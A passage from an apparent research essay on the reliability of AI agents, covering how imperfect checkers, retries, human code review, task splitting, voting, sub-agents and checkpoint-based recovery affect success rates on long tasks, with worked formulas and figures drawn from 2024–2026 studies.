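| 100 | 50% | 61% |

An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would stay at 90% and 99% however many attempts it had. Both calculations assume that the checker decides independently each time whether to accept an answer. In practice, a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong answer every time, so retrying lowers reliability most when the agent keeps producing new wrong answers until the suite fails to catch one.

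In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying until their code passed. They used short Python exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a larger set of hidden tests to determine whether accepted programs were correct.

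Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. One exercise asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

This limits how much reliability retrying can add. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs, the weak model can't match the strong one's reliability, no matter how many attempts it gets.

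Stroebl and colleagues also built a small mathematical model of the loop, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the AI model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

With these values, about 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. A rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so only 58% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are correct, and 42% of those accepted on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should give up after two attempts, even if computing is free.

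The experiments gave similar results. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

These were small exercises and weak models by today's standards, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the false accepts. For some model families, false accepts rose only slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The argument doesn't depend on the models, though, because it assumes only that the checker sometimes accepts wrong outputs and that tasks differ in difficulty.

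### Proofs and tests

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as a checker that never accepts a wrong proof, so *a* is zero. Retrying is then safe, because an agent that can't prove a theorem will use up its budget without getting a wrong proof accepted.

A proof shows that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to read the statement to check that it expresses what the user wanted. A sorting program with a proof that its output is in order may still lose half the entries if the statement doesn't require it to keep them all. Much of the work that takes people a day has no formal statement.

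Tests take less effort and apply to more work, but they show only that a program behaves correctly on the inputs someone chose. They can also reject correct work, as OpenAI found in its audits of programming benchmarks.

Tests also leave out much of what people want from code. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. Each change was a pull request, a proposal that becomes part of the project only if a maintainer accepts, or merges, it. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

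The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for inconsistency between reviewers. After the correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI-written changes was still 24 percentage points below the rate at which those changes passed the tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged.

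That half is a share of accepted outputs, not a false-accept rate, which also depends on the changes that failed the tests. The five AI models passed the tests on about 56% of problems. If every change that a maintainer would not merge counts as wrong, the tests accepted about 35% of wrong changes after the correction and 44% without it. Both figures rely on METR's assumption that no change that failed the tests was good enough to merge. METR found one exception in a small check of 27 problems.

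Maintainers rejected some of these changes because they failed to fix the problem or damaged other code, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon can ignore the second kind of fault, so the false-accept rate of the same tests depends on who will use the code. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable code.

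The choice of checker greatly affects the time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calculated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about eight minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and two minutes. These horizons are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and newer models may do better. METR considers the gap robust but says it can't tell from the data whether the gap is growing.

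### Models as checkers

Another model can judge work that has no tests. It can read a report or look at screenshots of what an agent did, but it may accept a wrong output because it looks right.

*VeriCUA* (2026) measured how often this happens with agents that operate phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop programs (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). In one setup, a model judged each run from images, and in another, a model wrote a program to check the result. The paper's own checker, also called VeriCUA, explores the application before writing its checks and can decline to give a verdict. The last column applies the formula to an agent with a 50% success rate.

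| Setting | Checker | Correct runs accepted (t) | Wrong runs accepted (a) | Accepted runs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Model judge | 70% | 15% | 82% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated checks | 85% | 17% | 83% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 88% | 8% | 92% |
| OSWorld | Model judge | 75% | 28% | 73% |
| OSWorld | Generated checks | 78% | 26% | 75% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 71% | 14% | 84% |
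| ScienceBoard | Model judge | 60% | 25% | 71% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated checks | 73% | 22% | 77% |

None of these checkers comes near a 1% false-accept rate, which is what an agent with a 50% success rate would need for 99% of its accepted runs to be correct. With VeriCUA, the agent would need a success rate of about 90% on AndroidWorld or 95% on OSWorld to reach that 99%.

How a checker gathers and weighs evidence seems to matter more than which model it uses. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared three checkers with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The paper's own checker scored 0.64 and 0.58 on two sets of runs, while an existing one, WebJudge, scored 0.44 and 0.26. Switching the older checkers to GPT-5.2 improved them only modestly.

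Some published figures look much better. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a model judge accepted 97.8% of 183 correct recordings of people using websites and rejected every empty run. The correct recordings were easy to accept because the judge used them as its reference. We can infer little from this test about how often the judge would accept plausible errors, since an empty run is far easier to reject than one that almost succeeded. On 3,689 runs by agents, the judge and a set of task-specific programs reached the same verdict 90.5% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the agent, though both can be wrong when they agree.

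The cheapest arrangement is to have the model that did the work check it. The model already has the relevant information, but it may miss an error because it still has the misunderstanding that caused it. Another option is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer, but this suits small steps with few possible answers better than whole projects.

### Errors that agent and checker share

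Adding a second checker can reduce false accepts. If two checkers each accept 10% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1%. For the 50% agent, this raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 90% to about 99%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 5% of wrong outputs contain an error that neither checker can detect, and that the checkers' other mistakes are independent. About 5.3% of wrong outputs would then pass both checkers, and only about 94% of the outputs that pass both would be correct. Adding checkers that miss the same errors would barely help. If a model writes both a program and its tests, it can misread the instructions and write a wrong program along with tests that the program passes.

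An extra check may not help with some of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced. In 13 of the 95 failed runs, the first fault occurred while the system was setting the goal, permissions or acceptance criteria. A checker given the same faulty brief could approve work that met the wrong goal. In nine other runs, the first fault occurred during verification. They did not measure how often the independent judges they favour would share the agents' errors.

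A false-accept rate measured on one agent's outputs reflects any errors that the agent and the checker share, but it may not carry over to another agent. Stroebl and colleagues found that different models had different false-accept rates on identical tests. A company that replaces its agent therefore has to measure the rate again, even if it keeps the same checker.

### Handing over tasks

An agent can also check itself by abstaining, which means handing a task to a person when it predicts that it will fail. The accepted-output formula still applies, with *t* as the share of the agent's successes that it keeps and *a* as the share of its failures that it keeps.

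How well this works depends on how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent agents do this unevenly. On GAIA, the agents' self-assessments also got modestly worse on harder tasks, though this varied a lot between models.

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to reach 99% reliability. Assume an agent succeeds on half its tasks and its confidence scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures. The first column is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure.

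| Successes ranked above failures | Tasks kept for 90% reliability | Tasks kept for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | fewer than 0.1% |
| 95% | 47% | 18% |

An agent at the 80% level would have to hand over almost all its tasks to be 99% reliable on the rest. The exact figures depend on the bell curves, because few scores lie at the extremes, but being fairly good on average at telling successes from failures clearly isn't enough to reach 99%.

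Checkers can abstain too. VeriCUA abstained on 22% of OSWorld runs and was 89% accurate on the rest, compared with 80% if every abstention counted as a rejection. Limiting the number of attempts serves a similar purpose. In the example from Stroebl and colleagues, a single rejection already made it likely that the task was hard, so handing the task to a person then would avoid many false accepts.

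### The cost of human review

A human reviewer can notice that the task itself made no sense, which a test can't do. But every task that an agent or an automatic checker hands to a person takes up that person's time. Review capacity grows slowly, and agents can produce work much faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it after ten months. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

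| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

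Approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, but less careful reading can let through many more wrong changes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent is right half the time and a reviewer accepts 95% of correct changes. The reviewer also accepts 5% of wrong changes after reading carefully and 50% after skimming. If the reviewer reads every change carefully, 95% of accepted changes are correct. If the reviewer skims half of the changes, the share falls to 78%.

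He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean the automated reviews caught enough errors, or that much of the earlier human review had caught few errors. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

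Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. Of 239 people surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the number and size of AI-written changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews.

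Data from public AI projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a human review. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

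He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output. According to the accepted-output formula, careful reading is most useful where the agent often fails and the automatic checks are weak. On a task where the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the tests accept 1% of wrong outputs, a reviewer would have to read about 900 accepted outputs to find one error.

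## When does splitting a task into small steps help?

A check on a finished task catches an early error only after the agent has done the rest of the work. Developers can instead split the task and give each part to a fresh model call or a separate agent. Splitting alone doesn't always raise the chance of success and can lower it.

### The effect of splitting alone

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h*, and its chance of success on shorter pieces of the same work follows a Weibull curve with the within-task shape *k*:

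p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A developer cuts the task into *n* equal parts, each of length *h/n*. If every part behaves like a fresh task, the agent completes any one of them with probability 2^(−(1/n)^k). All *n* parts must succeed, so the chance of completing the whole task is that probability multiplied by itself *n* times:

2^(−n × (1/n)^k) = 2^(−n^(1−k))

The table gives the results for eight parts.

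| Within-task shape | Success on each part | Success on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6 (falling hazard rate) | 82% | 20% |
| k = 1 (constant) | 92% | 50% |
| k = 2 (rising) | 99% | 92% |

If a task is split into eight steps, the agent goes through the early part of a run eight times and never reaches the late part. This helps if the hazard rate (the agent's risk of failing at a given moment if it hasn't already failed) rises during a task, and hurts if it falls.

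Hamilton's κ of 0.6 to 0.9 can't stand in for *k* in this formula. In the earlier example with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, *k* was 1, so splitting would make no difference, but using the κ of about 0.57 would predict a fall from 50% to 18%. Zhao's repeated-run estimates gave no clear sign that *k* is below 1.

### What developers can do with the parts

Splitting a task helps mainly because it lets each call start with a short context that contains only what the next part requires. This avoids the loss of accuracy that Sinha and colleagues found in long histories, especially those containing mistakes.

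A developer can also check each part before the next one begins. If the hazard rate is constant and the agent completes a task 50% of the time, it completes each eighth of that task 92% of the time. If a perfect check follows each part and the agent redoes only the failed parts, it does about 1.09 tasks' worth of work on average, compared with two when a single perfect check comes at the end.

Checking each part also saves work when the checks are imperfect, but it adds little reliability over a single check at the end unless the parts are easier to check than the whole. Suppose every check accepts all correct work and 10% of wrong work. Checking each of the eight parts makes 93% of finished tasks correct, compared with 91% for a single check at the end.

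Finally, small decisions allow voting by counting identical answers. Two answers about which piece to move next in a puzzle often match exactly. Counting wouldn't work for 20-page reports, because two of them will almost never match word for word.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined short contexts and voting in a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

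MAKER uses a separate model call for every move:

1. The software gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It discards any response that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. It counts each remaining response as a vote for that exact move and position. It keeps asking until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, the vote margin *d*. (The paper calls this number *k*.)
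4. It passes the winning position and move to a fresh call, which sees none of the earlier history.

The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per move, but Meyerson and colleagues estimated that gpt-4.1-mini would solve the whole puzzle more cheaply.

They discarded long responses because about 10% of those over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of the shorter ones. Badly formatted answers also tended to follow confused reasoning, so repairing the format would have kept some wrong answers in the vote.

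### How voting scales

Let *p* be the probability that one vote is correct. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. The correct answer's lead then goes up by one with probability *p* and down by one with probability 1 − *p*, until it reaches *d* or −*d*. This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory, and its solution gives the chance of a correct decision:

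1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

For a task of *s* steps, all of which must be correct, the chance of success is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)^(−s)

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99. With a margin of 3, the chance of a wrong decision is 1/99³, or about one in 970,000. Over 1,048,575 steps, that means an average of 1.08 wrong decisions and a 34% chance of making none. With a margin of 4, a wrong decision happens about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of making none is 99%.

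| Vote margin d | Average votes per step at 99% accuracy | Whole task, 99% accuracy per vote | Whole task, 99.9% accuracy per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Going from a margin of 3 to a margin of 4 therefore takes about a third more calls. The tail is equally long with either margin, because on any exponential curve the number of steps at 50% success is 69 times the number at 99% success. But the larger margin multiplies both numbers by about 99, so the number of steps at 99% success rises from about 9,800 to 965,000, which is more than the smaller margin allows at 50% success.

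For a fixed chance of success, the required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. At 99% accuracy per vote, a task 99 times as long needs a margin only one vote larger.

The formula also gives a lower cost for small steps. If the AI model had to give 100 moves in each response, two votes would agree only if all 100 moves matched. At the same margin and accuracy per move, the cost would be 2.7 times as high, and with 1,000 moves per response it would be about 23,000 times as high. These figures apply only if every step is equally difficult and errors are independent, as the formula assumes.

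Meyerson and colleagues calculated from tests on a sample of moves that a margin of 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. MAKER then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They ran the full puzzle only once, so the result shows that an error-free run is possible but not how often a run would succeed.

Most moves needed only a few votes, but one needed 18. In the sample responses for that move, the model misread a list of disks and mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Two wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but described different resulting positions, so the software counted them as separate answers. If their votes had been combined, it would have been harder for the correct answer to win.

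### What the puzzle leaves out

The prompt told the model to move the smallest disk clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Meyerson and colleagues supplied this complete strategy to test whether a model can carry out a plan. They acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle directly. In a day-long project, working out the steps may be a large part of the job.

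In another version, the model proposed and voted on ways to split a problem. With a large enough voting margin, it solved all the multiplications of two five-digit numbers, and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Each of these problems has a single right answer, but a programmer can write the same function in many correct ways. Voting on code would therefore require a judge to decide which versions are equivalent, and that judge could be wrong.

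Voting also requires the correct answer to be the most likely one at every step, because a single step where it isn't can ruin a run of a million steps. If a model is right only 40% of the time on one step and its wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by 3 votes gives the correct result 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 4 lowers that to 16%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. The player swaps *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a single row of cells, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. They again supplied the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini got nearly every move right, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Its typical mistake was to drop a checker from a long block of identical letters when writing out the new position. This mistake is less likely in the Towers of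 Hanoi because the disks have different numbers.

The paper's method, also called LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times. If the answers disagree, it asks the model to continue for eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It then takes a vote on the disputed move, counting only the continuations that match the moves already made.

| Method with o4-mini | Success, n = 11 (143 moves) | Success, n = 12 (168 moves) | Tokens per solution, n = 12 |
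|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| One move per call, vote margin 3 | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

The smallest possible step is not always the most reliable, because a little more context can turn a hard step into an easy one. On one move in a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from the position immediately before, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models fail on different moves, so votes from several models might share fewer errors, although they didn't test this.

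### Splitting software projects

Commercial coding agents can now decide to divide a project among sub-agents. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 354 tasks, with this feature on and off: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (running Kimi K3). The effect of turning it on ranged from a drop of 11.9 percentage points in the overall share of tasks solved for Claude Code to a rise of 2.3 points for Codex. Average token use rose to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the level without sub-agents.

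The effect depended on the kind of task. Each cell in the table gives the success rate with sub-agents, then without.

| Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing single issues (SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks) | 71%, 71% | 59%, 83% | 59%, 77% |
| Rewriting code in another language (RepoZero, 150 tasks) | 41%, 40% | 27%, 43% | 39%, 37% |
| Building a project from a description (NL2Repo, 26 tasks) | 58%, 35% | 65%, 58% | 46%, 58% |

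Sub-agents did the most harm on the single issues, where there was little to divide. The largest gain, for Codex on NL2Repo, was six more tasks out of 26, with one run of each task, so it may be partly due to luck.

One failed run shows how a sensible division can go wrong. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. The main agent spent 17.5 minutes writing the shared code, then assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents. It waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had up to two hours. Two reported back before the deadline stopped the rest. The main agent never tested the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. Both modes had the same time limits, so some of the losses in the table may reflect lost time rather than worse work.

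Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents pairs of requests that affect the same code. The requests in each pair represent two separate users rather than one task split in two, but the setup isolates the problem of combining the results.

Some pairs of requests required the two pieces of code to share an interface. If one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other expects a dictionary, their edits merge cleanly but the program fails. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 86% of these pairs, while two agents working in parallel without knowing of each other succeeded on 57%. When both requests changed the same code in conflicting ways, the figures were 62% and 16%. Mediratta and colleagues selected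 these pairs because they need coordination, so the figures don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary projects.

Each agent usually passed the tests for its own request. Letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss. Their messages tended to cover the right subjects, but some agents read them late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. More specific instructions may help with the simplest conflicts. *CooperBench* (2026), another test of paired coding agents, reports far fewer overlapping edits when the prompt requires agents to tell each other the exact line numbers they will change.

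When agents work one after another, the second has to find out what the first has done. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents partway through 75 tasks and had other agents take over. Successors that received notes or a record of the earlier work used 42% to 63% fewer prompt tokens than those that saw only the code. The effect on the share of tasks solved was smaller and varied between models, so this information mainly saved successors from repeating work.

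### Splitting research and office work

Research seems better suited to splitting because several agents can search in different places at once. According to *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal research benchmark. But the group used far more tokens, and a single agent might also have done better with a larger budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared arrangements with fixed computing budgets. The best multi-agent arrangement for web navigation did 9.2% better than a single agent, but every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another.

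Sub-agents must also pass their findings to the agent that writes the answer. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions. The agent finds that most activity on one tool comes from automated accounts, but it reports only the number of human logins, so a heavily used tool looks idle.

Rong He (2026) tried to estimate this loss in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*. In records of 600 research runs, an agent that received a single search result mentioned it in its next turn 57% of the time. In a separate set of 1,012 multi-agent runs, about one brief in 16 led to work that missed what the first agent had asked for. Together, these figures imply that adding a layer of sub-agents would leave the main agent with 54% of the findings it would otherwise have kept.

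The 54% is probably too pessimistic. An agent may ignore a search result because it is irrelevant, which does no harm, and the estimate counts a misunderstood brief as a total failure. The figure for briefs also depends mostly on runs from one multi-agent system. If that figure is roughly right, though, seven handoffs would all succeed only 64% of the time. This would reduce the chance of completing the eight-part task at the start of this section from 92% to 59% if *k* is 2, and from 50% to 32% if *k* is 1.

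Another benefit of splitting, according to Rong He, is that it keeps errors out of the main agent's context. With 400 findings and one layer of 20 sub-agents, the main agent reads only 20 summaries. Mistakes that a sub-agent leaves out of its summary disappear when it finishes, so they never reach the main agent's context, where they could affect everything that follows.

Santos varied only how finely the work was split. The task was to determine the value-added tax on 40 invented cross-border sales. This takes five decisions, from classifying the goods to deciding whether the seller or the customer must account for the tax. One worker making all five decisions was right in 72% of runs. Five workers making one decision each were right in 77%, and two arrangements in between reached 83%. The single worker most often went wrong when deciding which country's rules applied, while the five workers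 most often went wrong at the last decision, which depends on all the others.

The lead of the intermediate arrangements did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance, and a single agent with the same token budget came within 6.5 points of them, a gap that could be due to chance. When Santos then deliberately introduced faults, all the arrangements coped with timeouts and a failed tool. But a single false record in the correct format lowered accuracy in every arrangement, most of all where the work was most finely split, perhaps because each worker saw only the record and not the evidence behind it.

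## How much can recovery mechanisms repair?

Checks and small steps catch many errors before the next part of a task begins. When errors get through, the task can succeed only if the agent, its software or a person repairs them in time. A simple model shows how much such repairs can raise the success rate.

### A model with three states

At any step, a run is sound, contaminated by an error, or failed. A sound run picks up an error with probability *q* per step. At each step, a contaminated run becomes sound again with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated.

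On average, 1/*q* steps pass before an error enters, and another 1/(*b* + *r*) steps pass before the error either disappears or ruins the run. Each error is fatal with probability *b*/(*b* + *r*), so the run goes through an average of (*b* + *r*)/*b* errors, including the fatal one. Multiplying the number of errors by the steps per error gives the mean number of steps before failure:

(b + r)/b × (1/q + 1/(b + r)) = (q + b + r)/(q·b)

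Suppose an agent makes an error once in 100 sound steps (*q* = 0.01), and an error has a 10% chance per step of ruining the run (*b* = 0.1). Without recovery, the run lasts 110 steps on average. Halving the error rate raises the average to 210 steps. If the error rate stays at 0.01 but the agent has a 40% chance per step of repairing an error (*r* = 0.4), it repairs four errors in five and the run lasts 510 steps on average.

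However, the mean gives little information about the tail. A run that ends while contaminated has not failed yet, but its result is wrong, so the table counts only runs that end in a sound state.

| | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 69 | 1 |
| Recovery during the run | 344 | 1 |
| Recovery during the run and after the last step | 352 | 5 |

In the middle row, about 2% of the runs still going contain an unrepaired error at any given moment, so the success rate can't reach 99% even on a task of a few steps. The last row assumes that the agent keeps looking for errors after its last step and makes no new ones while it looks. Both horizons are then about five times as long as without recovery, and the length of the tail doesn't change.

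The model assumes that the three probabilities never change and that all errors are alike. Its most important assumption is that recovery fully restores a sound state. If half of apparent repairs left the error in place, the true *r* would be 0.2 and the mean would fall from 510 steps to 310.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that asking a model to reconsider its answers can also spoil correct ones, and recommends that evaluations count spoiled answers as well as repaired errors. If such spoiling doubled *q* to 0.02, the mean would fall to 260 steps.

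### How often agents recover on their own

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents recovered from naturally occurring errors in 1,259 recorded runs on websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help.

The next table converts repair rates into run lengths, again with *q* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.1. The figure for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, comes from *ReflectPO* (2026), which used another model as the judge and counted individual wrong steps. The last column is calculated and shows only the effect a given repair rate would have if everything else were equal.

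| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors repaired | Mean steps before failure in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use over several turns | 19% | 133 |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 33% | 159 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 46% | 194 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 61% | 266 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 66% | 303 |

The two Claude models attempted largely the same tasks, so their results are the most comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1.9 errors per run and left 1.05 of them unrepaired. Its successor made 1.0 errors per run and left 0.35 unrepaired. The newer model made fewer errors and repaired a larger share of them, and the drop in errors contributed slightly more to the improvement.

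Most repairs were quick. The median was two steps on desktop and browser tasks and three on the separate set of website tasks, although one repair took 78 steps. In about a quarter of the repairs, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For example, it might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product.

Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every marked error, 18% of those in which they repaired some and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Repairing only some errors was therefore no better than repairing none, which fits the assumption that a single remaining error can ruin a run. But tasks with easily repaired errors may also be easier in other ways, so the gap between 60% and 21% probably overstates the benefit of recovery. Some unrepaired errors were also harmless, since agents completed some tasks without repairing any.

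An agent that had already repaired one error went on to repair 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another explanation is that some types of error are easy to repair every time.

Older models often got stuck at the first obstacle. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs by two OpenAI models. They attributed more than a third of GPT-4's 31 failures to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of 32 for the later o1. Because the comparison covers only failures, it doesn't show how often either model recovered.

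The software that runs an agent can also prevent recovery. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), simulated hardware faults corrupted the output of Qwen3.6-27B. When a fault produced a malformed tool call, the software returned an error and allowed another turn, and the agent recovered in 24% of cases. It never recovered from faults that made it repeat a single token until it reached its output limit, because the software treated that turn as a lack of progress and ended the run.

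METR's time horizons already include any recovery that an agent manages during a run. Multiplying a 12-hour horizon by five because the agent repairs four errors in five would therefore count that recovery twice. Only recovery mechanisms that the tested agents lacked could lengthen the horizon.

### What each mechanism restores

| Mechanism | What it can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
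| Noticing a deviation | Nothing until somebody acts on it | The correct state |
| Retrying an action | A step that never took effect | A step that was the wrong choice |
| Replanning | The choice of next steps | Damaged files, or a false belief that the new plan shares |
| Returning to a checkpoint | Saved files and conversation | Anything outside the saved state |
| Compensating | The net result, such as an account balance after a refund | The past, such as an email that someone has read |
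| Handing over to a person | Whatever that person can repair | Lost time, and errors that nobody has flagged |

Every other recovery mechanism requires the agent or a checker to notice the error. Where that job falls to a checker, a wrong output that the checker accepts never triggers a repair. Even noticing an error achieves little if the new plan keeps the same mistaken belief, as it did in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

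A checkpoint has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions at step 5, writes a plan based on the misunderstanding, and discovers at step 60 that its work doesn't fit together. Returning to step 40 restores the flawed plan, so the agent makes the same mistakes again. Returning to step 4 would remove the plan, but the agent could misread the instructions again. This is why Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have sufficed in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

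### A trial of checkpoints

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared long-task success with and without checkpoints. The paper's software saves the agent's conversation and working files before each decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the files and conversation from that point and adds the note.

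One benchmark has 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements that the agent must satisfy together. After each submission, a program describes the first unmet requirement. A run ends when the agent satisfies all the requirements or fails the same one five times in a row.

With GPT-5.4, checkpoints raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%, removing about two thirds of the failures. The gain over the best alternative was modest on the third of tasks with the shortest runs and much larger on the others. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, checkpoints raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts lowered it to 70.8%.

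One task shows why returning to an intermediate point can be better than either carrying on or starting over. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and then catalogue a set of test files, including six that were deliberately broken. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken files with valid ones.

- An agent that carried on recreated six broken files, but they didn't match the originals.
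- An agent that started over got the originals back each time but lost its repairs to the library. It failed in all 26 attempts.
- An agent with checkpoints returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and finished the task.

Zhuang and colleagues copied 50 runs that had already failed and let agents continue each one from the same point, both with and without checkpoints. Agents with checkpoints rescued 15 of the 50 runs, compared with four for agents without them.

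Leaving out parts of the mechanism could make it worse than useless:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full version | 87.8% |
| Restores files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| No checkpoints | 62.2% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

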